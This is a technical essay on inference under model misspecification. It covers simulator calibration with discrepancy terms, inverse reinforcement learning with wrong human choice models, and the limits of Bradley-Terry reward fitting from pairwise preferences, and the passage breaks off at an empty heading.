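Xie and Xu proved that, with normal noise of variance v and inputs drawn uniformly at random, the posterior for θ approaches a normal distribution centred on the L2 estimate. They assume a sufficiently smooth response, a kernel of matching smoothness and a unique best fit. The limiting covariance is 4v V⁻¹WV⁻¹/n, where V is the curvature of the squared distance at θ* and W is the average of the simulator's squared gradient (a matrix if there are several parameters). In the straight-line example, V = 2/3 and W = 1/3, so the variance is 3v/n.

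In this example, the ordinary least-squares estimator has variance (3v + 0.048)/n. The 0.048 comes from the gap between the line and the curve. It adds less than 2% to the variance if v = 1, but makes the variance 2.6 times as large if v = 0.01. Fitting the response curve first removes this term and gives the smallest limiting variance of any regular estimator. The resulting posterior also has the right width, unlike the posterior that ignores the simulator's error.

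### Posteriors built from a loss

A Gibbs posterior, or general Bayesian posterior, keeps a prior on θ but replaces the log-likelihood with a loss:

posterior(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−w Lₙ(θ)).

Here Lₙ(θ) is the total loss on n observations and w is a positive scale. Overstall and McGree's general Bayesian L2 calibration belongs to this family. Under the usual regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the θ with the smallest expected loss, a target that is again unique by definition. This holds for any fixed w and any prior that gives weight to the region around that θ.

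Choosing w is difficult because a loss, unlike a log-likelihood, has no natural scale. Suppose Lₙ is a sum of squared errors and the analyst sets w to 1. If she records weld diameters in millimetres instead of centimetres, every squared error becomes 100 times as large and the posterior becomes ten times narrower. Her stated uncertainty changes even though the welds and the best θ are the same.

With a normal likelihood of known noise variance v, w would be 1/(2v). An analyst who doesn't trust that likelihood can choose w so that the posterior's spread matches how much the estimate varies between data sets. For a single parameter this gives w = V/J, where V is now the expected curvature of one observation's loss and J is the variance of its derivative. In the straight-line example with v = 1, w is about 0.49. With several parameters, w has the same limitation as the learning rate discussed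 earlier. If the data have no noise and come from a fixed design, the estimate doesn't vary between data sets, and the analyst has to justify w in some other way.

### A discrepancy that cannot imitate the parameter

Plumlee kept the discrepancy term but changed its prior to agree with the definition of θ. His starting point is that θ minimises the L2 loss. If the minimum lies inside the permitted range, the derivative of the loss is zero there:

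−2 ∫ g(x) [y(x) − f(x, θ)] dx = 0, where g(x) = ∂f(x, θ)/∂θ.

The expression in square brackets is the discrepancy, so the definition implies

∫ g(x) δ(x) dx = 0.

Plumlee calls this orthogonality, meaning that no part of the discrepancy looks like the effect of a small change in θ. Andrews and colleagues would call such a part undetectable error. The definition of θ used here removes it from the discrepancy by counting it as part of θ. If there are several parameters, each has its own orthogonality condition.

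Plumlee's earlier example with two inputs provides a check of this condition. At the least-squares value θ ≈ 0.022, the gradient is 1.249 at the first input and 2.248 at the second, so the condition is 1.249 δ₁ + 2.248 δ₂ = 0. The discrepancies at this θ are 0.27 at the first input and −0.15 at the second, which satisfy the condition up to rounding. Because both gradients are positive, this definition of θ rules out discrepancies of the same sign, which the usual prior favours.

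To build the condition into the prior, Plumlee replaces the kernel r(x, x′) with

r(x, x′) − h(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ h(x′),

where h(x) is the prior covariance between δ(x) and ∫gδ, and H is the prior variance of ∫gδ. This is the covariance that remains after conditioning the process on ∫gδ = 0. In the straight-line example g(x) = x. Multiplying x² = θx + δ(x) by x and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/4 = θ/3, so θ = 0.75 whatever kernel the analyst started with.

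Xie and Xu compared three methods on Plumlee's 4x + x sin 5x example, where the measurements stop at x = 0.8 and the L2 projection is 3.56.

| Method | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 3.11 | 0.48 | 2.15 to 3.94 |
| Bayesian projected | 3.41 | 0.06 | 3.36 to 3.60 |
| Orthogonal discrepancy | 3.60 | 0.09 | 3.42 to 3.77 |

Both methods that define θ by the L2 loss give much narrower intervals that contain 3.56, but one data set can't establish their coverage. The projected posterior has to extrapolate the response beyond 0.8, which may explain why its mean is low. Xie and Xu acknowledge that judging the Kennedy–O'Hagan mean by its distance from 3.56 would be unfair, because that method has a different target.

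However, the derivative of the L2 loss is also zero at local minima and maxima, as Gu and Wang (2017) point out in *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction*. In their example, the true response is x cos(3x/2) + x for x between 0 and 5, and the simulator is sin(θx) + x. The best fit is at θ ≈ 1.88, but there is a local minimum near 0.26 and local maxima near 1.06 and 2.62. With 15 observations, the orthogonal method's likelihood had a peak at each of these four values. The target is unique only if the loss has a single stationary point, as it does when the simulator is linear in θ, or if something else excludes the other stationary points. Gu and Wang note that an informative prior on θ can sometimes exclude them. Checking second derivatives would exclude the maxima, but this would be complicated, and some simulators aren't twice differentiable.

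### Penalising large discrepancies

Gu and Wang's own method, the scaled Gaussian process, makes large discrepancies less probable without forbidding any. They start from a Gaussian process and multiply the probability of each function δ by a factor proportional to

exp( −λ ∫δ(x)² dx / 2σ² ),

for a region of unit volume. When λ is zero, this is the Kennedy–O'Hagan prior. A larger λ gives more weight to values of θ with a small L2 loss.

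For measurements without noise, the simplified version that Gu and Wang use in practice amounts to replacing the score Qₙ(θ) with

Qₙ(θ) + (λ/n) Σ ε(xᵢ, θ)².

If the analyst holds λ fixed and the inputs fill the region evenly, this approaches the squared native norm plus λ times the squared L2 norm. In the straight-line example with the exponential kernel and a correlation length of 1, the minimiser is 0.964 when λ is 0, 0.806 when it is 10 and 0.757 when it is 100. As λ grows, the target moves towards the L2 projection but doesn't reach it for any finite λ. If σ² is fixed too, the posterior never narrows to a point.

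Gu and Wang set λ = n/2, a choice they call ad hoc. The second term is then half the ordinary sum of squares. It grows with n while the first term levels off, so the estimate eventually approaches the L2 projection. Xie and Xu report that a closely related estimator also converges to the L2 projection if the analyst chooses its two penalties carefully, though more slowly than their own method does.

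One of Gu and Wang's experiments shows the effect of this choice of λ. The simulator predicts a constant θ, and the task is to distinguish the true value, 0, from 1 using 200 strongly correlated observations. With an ordinary Gaussian process, the log-likelihood was higher at the true value by only 0.93 on average, about the difference that two independent observations would give. With the scaled process, the difference was 49.59, but Gu and Wang generated the data for that case from the scaled process itself, whose discrepancies are smaller. The extra term in the score above contributes λ/2 = 50 to the expected difference, and doubling λ would raise that contribution to 100. The gain therefore comes from assuming that discrepancies are small, which was true of the data in this experiment, and not from extracting more information from the same observations.

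They also calibrated a model of Kīlauea, a volcano in Hawaii, using 500 points from each of two satellite radar images of ground movement. The Kennedy–O'Hagan method gave a magma chamber depth of about 5,000 metres, the scaled process about 2,700 metres, and an earlier analysis with no discrepancy term about 2,300 metres. When the simulator was used without the estimated discrepancy, its mean squared error on the two images was 11% and 15% lower with the scaled process than with the Kennedy–O'Hagan method. With the discrepancy added, the Kennedy–O'Hagan method predicted slightly better on both.

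These results leave the chamber's depth uncertain. Gu and Wang call parameters interpretable if the simulator alone predicts well with them, and the shallower chamber does better by that standard. Its agreement with the earlier estimate is weak evidence, because an analysis without a discrepancy term also favours values that fit well. If the simulator leaves out something that affects the ground movement, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

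### Best fit and physical constant

A target defined by fit may not be the physical quantity it is named after. Plumlee accepts this objection and treats the parameter as an artefact of the true response, the simulator and the chosen loss, even where it has a physical meaning.

We can test the objection numerically with his falling-ball example. The ball starts at 8 metres with a velocity of −1 metre per second. Gravity is 10 metres per second squared, and air resistance, which the simulator leaves out, reduces the downward acceleration by 0.2 times the squared velocity. Xie and Xu computed the L2 projection over the first second of the fall and got an initial velocity of −1.64 and a gravity of 5.90. The table compares the simulator's predicted heights at these values with the true heights.

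| | Height after 1 second in air | Height after 1 second in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 3.52 | 2.00 |
| Simulator with the true constants | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Simulator with the L2 projection | 3.41 | 3.41 |

The reply that L2 calibration suits prediction is correct for the same ball in the same air. The wrong constants predict far better there than the right ones, because the low value for gravity compensates for the drag missing from the model. In a vacuum there is no drag, and predictions from the same constants are off by 1.41 metres. Someone who wants to use the constants in another setting therefore has good reason to reject the L2 projection, even though it is unique and easy to estimate.

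Xie and Xu suggest changing the loss to reflect what the parameters mean. They add ten times the squared difference between v₀ and the ball's actual initial velocity, and ten times the squared difference between −g and its actual initial acceleration. The minimiser becomes v₀ = −0.97 and g = 9.79. They count this as a success because gravity on Earth is about 9.8, but in this example it is 10. The ball starts at 1 metre per second, and drag at that speed reduces its acceleration by 0.2, so the acceleration penalty pulls g towards 9.8. A larger penalty would bring g closer to 9.8, not to 10. The change still helps a great deal, because it uses the start of the motion, when the ball is moving slowly and drag matters least. But it requires an estimate of the ball's acceleration at a single instant, which is hard to obtain from noisy heights.

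### What knowledge of the error can settle

In their simple-machine example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan fitted a linear simulator to a curved response. Adding a Gaussian process discrepancy recovered the true parameter only when the discrepancy's prior was realistic. According to Xie and Xu, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan constrained the process with information about the discrepancy's derivative.

A hypothetical machine illustrates why the constraint matters. Without friction it would deliver work x for effort x, but friction takes away 0.1x². The simulator predicts θx, so the true θ is 1. If efforts are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the model has no discrepancy term, the posterior for θ concentrates on 0.7.

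The analyst can add a Gaussian process discrepancy with the exponential kernel, a correlation length of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With a flat prior on θ and unlimited noise-free data, the posterior mean is then 0.65, and the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 1.08, which contains the true value. With a discrepancy standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would run from 0.44 to 0.87 and exclude the true value.

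Suppose she also knows that friction can't add work, so the discrepancy is never positive. At the best-fitting value, θ = 0.7, the discrepancy would be 0.3x − 0.1x², which is positive for every effort below 3, so she can reject that value. θ must be at least as large as the ratio of work to effort at every input she has tested. If the lowest tested effort is 0.5, that ratio is 0.95 and the identified set is θ ≥ 0.95.

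To get a single value she needs a stronger fact, for example that the share of work lost to friction vanishes as the effort approaches zero. Then θ equals the slope of the response at zero, which is 1. If she has no data below 0.5, she still has to extrapolate this slope from higher efforts, so her prior on smoothness affects the answer again. If she has data down to zero, the fact about friction makes the value unique. If friction did not behave this way, the posterior would be just as narrow but in the wrong place.

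### When more measurements help

Another approach is to measure several outputs that depend on the same θ, which Arendt, Apley and Chen have studied. Each output has its own discrepancy:

yⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x, θ) + δⱼ(x).

Extra outputs help identify θ only if the modeler knows something about how the discrepancies are related or how large they are. If the discrepancies are unrestricted, each δⱼ can absorb whatever its simulator leaves unexplained.

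A common choice is to give the remainders independent Gaussian process priors. With fixed variances and noise-free data, the squared native norms of the remainders add up in the log posterior, each divided by its variance. Using ten outputs with similar remainders instead of one therefore reduces the posterior standard deviation by a factor of about √10. The reduction is justified if the outputs' errors are independent and tend to cancel. If all ten share an error, the posterior narrows around the same wrong value, as it did for the ten laboratories that used one faulty reference sample.

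Adding a second output can even make the estimate of gravity less accurate, as the falling ball shows. Suppose the analyst records the ball's velocity as well as its height and minimises the sum of the two squared errors, in metres and metres per second. The best value for gravity falls from 5.90 to 5.40, further from the true value of 10. Drag affects both outputs, and it bends the velocity curve more than the height curve.

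A measurement in which the missing effect is small would be much more useful. If she drops a denser ball with a hundredth of the drag, the L2 projection for gravity is about 9.93. She would have no reason to prefer 9.93 to 5.90 unless she knew that density reduces the effect of drag. In the machine example, she could measure the discrepancy itself. If all the work lost to friction turns into heat and she captures all of it, she will find 0.1x² units of heat at effort x. Adding the heat to the work gives x, so θ is 1 at every effort she tests, and she needs no prior on the discrepancy.

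## Inferring rewards from behaviour with a wrong model of the person

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from his actions. It requires a choice model, and the usual choice models are much simpler than people are. An engineer who doubts her simulator can look for a measurement in which the missing effect is small, such as the fall of a denser ball. Such a measurement is harder to find for a person's wants, because his actions also depend on his habits, beliefs and mistakes.

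### From actions to rewards

The analyst describes the person's surroundings as a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores every step from state s through action a to state s′. The person cares about the return,

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. His policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

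*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies the three most common models of how a person chooses actions. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return he can get after taking action a in state s. In the optimal model, he always takes an action with the highest Q. In the Boltzmann-rational model, he takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so better actions are more likely, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With two options, one step and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the maximum-entropy model, he maximises his return plus a bonus, weighted by α, for the randomness of his policy.

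### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

The ambiguity of a choice model is the set of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour under that model. If the model is right, this set is the identified set for the reward.

The standard example is potential shaping. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra terms add up to

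[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because all the other terms cancel. Every return from s₀ changes by the same amount whatever the person does, so all three models predict the same behaviour as before.

Shaping rewards the person for entering a high-potential state and takes away an equal amount, discounted at his own rate, when he leaves. Suppose γ = 0.95 and one state has a potential of 1,000, while all the others have zero. The person gains 950 on entering that state and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later, which is worth −950 at the time of entry. Shaping therefore gives him no reason to seek out the state or avoid it.

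Chance creates another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a lottery ticket wins 10% of the time. A reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing has the same expected value as a reward of 1 either way, so we can't tell the two apart from the person's choices about this lottery. If the chance of winning rose to 50%, the ticket would be worth 5 under the first reward function and still 1 under the second. Skalse and Abate use the term S′-redistribution for changing the rewards of individual outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. They proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant.

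*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that when rewards depend only on the state and the action, behaviour identifies them only up to a potential. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the rewards consistent with the behaviour always include the logarithm of the policy itself. If a man takes his umbrella on 90% of rainy mornings, a reward of log 0.9 for taking it and log 0.1 for leaving it explains his behaviour perfectly. But that reward doesn't depend on whether he gets wet, so it would still favour the umbrella if someone built a covered walkway from his door to the station.

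### Planners and rewards

So far the choice model has been correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst can learn when she doesn't know how rational the person is. They call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a planner. The person's planner includes all of his biases and competence, but the analyst observes only the policy it produces. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses the planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is.

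Suppose a man buys a slice of cake every afternoon. Three pairs of planner and reward perfectly predict this and everything else he does.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants it |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants to avoid it and always does the opposite of what he wants |
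| Takes the same actions whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |

A friend might offer a fourth pair, in which he wants to lose weight but gives in when he is tired.

A robot built to help him can't avoid the risk of a large loss by choosing a cautious policy. For any reward function R, a policy's shortfall from the best possible return under R plus its shortfall under −R equals the gap between the best and worst possible returns under R, so at least one of the shortfalls is half that gap or more. Both R and −R fit the man's behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, so the robot can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

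### Why simplicity does not pick the intended pair

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can have a program much shorter than the policy's own. Each of the three pairs in the table adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are close to the minimum. Simplicity can't determine the sign of the reward either, because changing the sign of both the planner and the reward in the friend's pair adds almost nothing to its length.

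A description of the friend's pair must also include how strong the man's weakness for cake is and when it affects his choices. Suppose this makes the description 900 bits longer than that of the first pair in the table. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the first pair is about 10²⁷¹ times as probable as the friend's. No observation will change this ratio, because the two pairs predict the same behaviour.

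Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are simple, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the intended pair is more complex, and their arguments for this are qualitative. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that treats this effect as a bias has to specify its size in each case. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and their answers can change with the order of the questions, which suggests that the policy alone does not contain this information. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour already had separate parts for goals and planning, labelling them might take few extra bits and the conjecture could fail, but the problem of the sign would remain.

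The planner and reward are like the discrepancy and parameter in calibration. In the welding example, any contact resistance fits if the discrepancy absorbs the remainder, and here any reward fits if the planner absorbs it. The simplicity prior, like the Gaussian process prior, favours some explanations of the remainder over others. But a simulator with one unknown usually leaves a visible misfit when the analyst removes the discrepancy. A flexible reward function still fits exactly when the person is assumed to be perfectly rational, as the first pair in the table shows. An interval like that of Andrews and colleagues needs a visible misfit, so it can't be used here.

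### What people know about each other's mistakes

People work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. On this view, inferring rewards is possible but requires some premises from outside the behaviour.

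They illustrate such outside information with a poker hand. Alice has a full house and calls. She may want Bob's money and believe from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are opposites. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell which she has. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the labels in the procedure mean what they seem to mean, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

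More human data can also help. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards someone knows or can label, and learning from it how behaviour relates to reward. Suppose a woman chooses A over B 88% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2. In the Boltzmann-rational model, β times the difference in reward is 2, but her choices don't determine either factor. The analyst then offers her pairs of payments that differ by £1, and she takes the larger one 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. If β is the same in both tasks, A is worth £2 more to her than B. Her choices between payments also rule out the planner that always does the opposite of what she wants, provided that she wants more money.

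That last assumption is normative, but few people would dispute it. It is less clear that people make the same mistakes with small payments as they do in decisions that matter to them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties when they tried in 2019 to learn the choice model and the reward in separate steps.

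*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that a user's bias cannot always be identified from behaviour, because a biased user in one environment can be indistinguishable from an unbiased user in a rescaled one. For example, someone who counts good news double behaves like an unbiased person whose good news is twice as good. The paper's remedy is active intervention, in which the analyst sets the outcomes herself and so knows how good the news was. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops a different assumption, that the person's policy stays fixed. A newcomer to a city may eat at a bad restaurant because he has not yet found a better one, and an analyst who ignores this could conclude that he likes the food there.

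### Which errors about people do no harm

Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper defines robustness precisely. Let f be the choice model that the analyst assumes and g the rule that the person really follows, each a function from rewards to policies. If the true reward is R*, an analyst with unlimited data learns the policy g(R*) and settles on some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if, for every R*, every such R_H is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one when f is the correct model. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

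| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None; the model fails even when it is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any in which every action has some probability and the best actions are the most probable | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong α |

A wrong β can be harmless. Suppose the person has β = 2 and the analyst assumes 1. When one option is worth 1 more than another, he chooses it 88% of the time, and she infers a difference of 2. All her inferred rewards are twice as large as they should be, so they still rank every policy correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same for its own model, but excludes people who never err, because it needs some random choices to identify the reward.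 The doubling is harmless only if his rewards are used alone. If a planner adds them to another person's, he gets twice the influence he should.

If β varies between states, perhaps because the person is more careful at work than at home, the guarantee weakens. The analyst still finds the best policy, but may misjudge which of two imperfect policies is better.

Potential shaping is harmless only if the analyst has the discount factor right. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.95 and she assumes 0.94. The rewards that fit his behaviour equally well under her model then include some that add 940 on entering a certain state and subtract 1,000 one step later. These amounts cancel under her discount factor, but under his they produce a loss of 10. If the potential were a million instead of 1,000, the loss would be 10,000, enough to outweigh his other rewards, and his behaviour still would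 not rule out such a reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure such errors on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the analyst can't guarantee any error bound below 0.5. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities. These results describe the worst case among all the rewards that fit the behaviour. An analyst whose prior favours small rewards would not choose a potential of a million, so a discount error of 0.01 might have little effect on her result. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these results, but only if the restricted set contains the true reward.

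They also proved that no continuous choice model is robust to small changes in the policy. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a 50.25% chance of being chosen over B if A is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% if it is worth 0.01 less, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Requiring all reward functions to have the same overall size doesn't help, because almost all of that size could come from shaping, which has no effect on behaviour. The result may matter less in practice than it seems to, because their measure ignores how strongly the person cares, and mistaking the preference of someone who is nearly indifferent may do little harm.

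### Small model errors and large reward errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, suppose that a few parameters θ determine the reward and that the analyst estimates them by maximum likelihood. Their Theorem 2 applies when actions are continuous. For any data set, any assumed model and any small ε, there is a person whose policy is within ε of the model in KL divergence, in every state and for every θ, but the squared error in estimating that person's θ is more than half the largest possible. This holds even though the observed actions are the ones that person was most likely to take.

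In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, favouring high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The analyst observes a single choice, exactly 1, and infers that θ is about 1. But the analyst's model leaves out a quirk. If θ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1 than the model predicts. With an interval 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence between person and model is only about 0.006, yet the correct inference is that θ is near 0.

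As in the brittleness results of Owhadi and colleagues, someone has to build the worst case around the data. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in θ, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between person and model,

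where the divergence is an average over the states he visits, at the true θ.

With unlimited data, moving from the true θ to the best-fitting one improves the average log-likelihood by at most the KL divergence, because no model can predict a person better than his own policy does. Strong concavity implies that the improvement is at least c/2 times the squared distance between these two values of θ. The squared error is therefore at most 2/c times the divergence, so halving the bound on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

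The constant c can be small. Suppose θ, the difference in reward between two options, lies between 0 and 4. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, c is then about 0.018. At θ = 4, the model predicts that the person picks the worse option 1.8% of the time. If the person actually picks it 2.4% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.0009, but the estimate of θ falls to 3.7. The bound allows an error of 0.32, which is close to the actual error of 0.3.

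Strong concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a person on a small grid for whom going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, and they also criticise the assumption that only one reward fits best and the use of ordinary distance between reward parameters. By this measure, a reward and a hundred times that reward are far apart even though they rank all policies identically, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

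Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in two settings. In grids of 8 by 4 squares, a simulated person could reach a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and 30% of his moves went in an unintended direction. He either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. The second setting was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a craft on a pad, and the researchers tried to infer the pad's position from the player's behaviour. They trained a neural network to imitate ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways. Their assumed model of the player mixed this imitation with a near-optimal player in different proportions. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error in the inferred position. In the simulated cases too, when the assumed model diverged only slightly from the simulated person, the reward error was also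 small.

These experiments support the claim that better models of people lead to better rewards, but in each one the analyst knew the form of the reward and had only one number to infer. Mixing in more of the human policy also corrects every error at once, whereas a researcher who improves a model of human behaviour may fix one bias and leave the others. For specific biases, the theoretical guarantee can be too weak to help. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula of Hong and colleagues gives an upper bound of 500 on the KL divergence, while the squared error in their grids could not exceed 9 in any case.

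### Options the person never considered

An analyst can be right about how a person chooses but wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because he never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging.

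Suppose a commuter knows two routes, which take 40 and 45 minutes, and takes the shorter. A robot considers it equally likely that each minute of travel is worth −0.1 or +0.1 to him, and uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1. If it knows his options, it assigns a probability of 62% to the hypothesis that he dislikes travelling. If it wrongly assumes that he chose among routes of 20, 25 and 40 minutes, that probability falls to 10%. Observing more such trips would make the robot more confident but no more accurate, and after ten it would put the odds that he enjoys long journeys at about six billion to one.

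Freedman and colleagues compared several kinds of mistake in four simulated grids, with 24 cases of each kind. Regret here is the return the robot loses by assuming the wrong options instead of the right ones, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| The real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
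| Some real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| The real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

The median was zero in every row, and a few very bad cases, the worst at 24.7, raised the mean in the last row. That row is the only one where the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers, as the commuter's was. When it is, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. If the 45-minute route is added to the robot's list, the probability that the commuter dislikes travelling rises from 10% to 18%. This agrees with Freedman and colleagues' suggestion that robots should err towards assuming too many options.

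They also proved that the effects of such mistakes can average to zero. If the person would make the same choice from either set, and each mistake is as likely as its reverse, every loss has a matching gain. Real oversights are rarely so symmetric. In another experiment, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that he had also considered stopping elsewhere, which produced a regret of 0.666.

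### Where the comparison with simulators breaks down

Kennedy and O'Hagan gave the discrepancy a prior that does not depend on θ. This independence is often implausible for people, because how much someone wants a thing affects how carefully he chooses. Suppose a man's β equals the difference in reward between his options. He chooses a prize worth 1 over nothing with log-odds of 1, and a prize worth 2 over nothing with log-odds of 4. An analyst who assumes β = 1 will infer rewards of 1 and 4. If she must choose for him between the smaller prize for certain and a 30% chance of the larger one, she will take the gamble, because she values it at 1.2. It is worth only 0.6 to him. She could detect the error by observing his choices between the two prizes, where her inferred rewards predict log-odds of 3 and the actual log-odds are 1, but she may not have those observations.

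A second difference is that physicists can check an estimate of gravity from a falling ball with a separate pendulum experiment, but no instrument measures a reward. An analyst can ask the person what he wants, pay him or give him more time to think, but each of these only gives her more behaviour, which she needs a choice model to interpret. She can test one choice model against another if she assumes that the person wants the same things across situations, but she can't compare either model with the reward itself.

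The third difference is in how people use the result. In a Kennedy–O'Hagan prediction, the estimated discrepancy can make up for an error in θ. Similarly, an inferred planner and reward can together predict a person's behaviour correctly even when both are wrong. But a robot that acts on the inferred reward replaces the human planner with its own, which doesn't compensate for the error in the reward. In the cake example, both pairs predict the man's behaviour perfectly, but a robot using the reward from the first pair would make sure he got his cake every day, while one using the reward from the second would try to stop him.

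The robot may also act in circumstances that the person never faced. Hong and colleagues give no bound on how well a robot would perform with the reward it infers, because some environments amplify small errors in a reward. Skalse and Abate show that a reward inferred with any of the standard choice models may give the wrong optimal policy after the transition probabilities change, even if the model is correct. Demonstrations from several environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that rewards transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the data do not fully identify the reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing a person in more environments does not necessarily separate his planner from his reward, because a planner that always does the opposite of what he wants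 can explain his behaviour in every environment.

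## What a reward fitted to pairwise preferences converges to

Asking people which of two responses they prefer is simpler than watching them act, because the analyst chooses the options and knows that the person saw both. She still needs a model of how people choose, and for the Bradley–Terry model we can calculate the limit of the fitted rewards as answers accumulate. When the model is wrong, this limit depends on how often she asks about each pair.

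### What the fitted rewards have to match

Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that an annotator prefers response i to response j, and let wᵢⱼ be the share of all comparisons that pair i with j. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)). With unlimited data, maximum likelihood picks the rewards that maximise

L(r) = Σ wᵢⱼ [ pᵢⱼ log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) log σ(rⱼ − rᵢ) ],

where the sum runs over pairs. Differentiating with respect to rᵢ and setting the result to zero gives one condition for each response:

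Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ.

The left side is how often the model predicts response i will win against all its opponents, and the right side is how often it actually wins. The fitted model therefore matches every response's total wins, even if its predicted win rate is wrong for every individual pair.

L is concave, so if the comparisons link all the responses, directly or through others, there is only one solution, up to a constant added to every reward. The rewards stay finite only if no group of responses always beats the rest. Bayesian analysts with different priors will agree on the reward differences in the limit, as they did on the slope of the straight line fitted to a curve.

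Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states that some set of rewards fits every pair exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Those rewards then satisfy the conditions above whatever the weights are, so the design affects only how quickly the estimates converge. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a similar result for language models, assuming that preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model based on an ideal language model's own probabilities and that this ideal model is among the candidates. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the choice of responses to compare affects the bound only through a constant that measures how well they cover what the ideal model would write.

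### Three responses to one prompt

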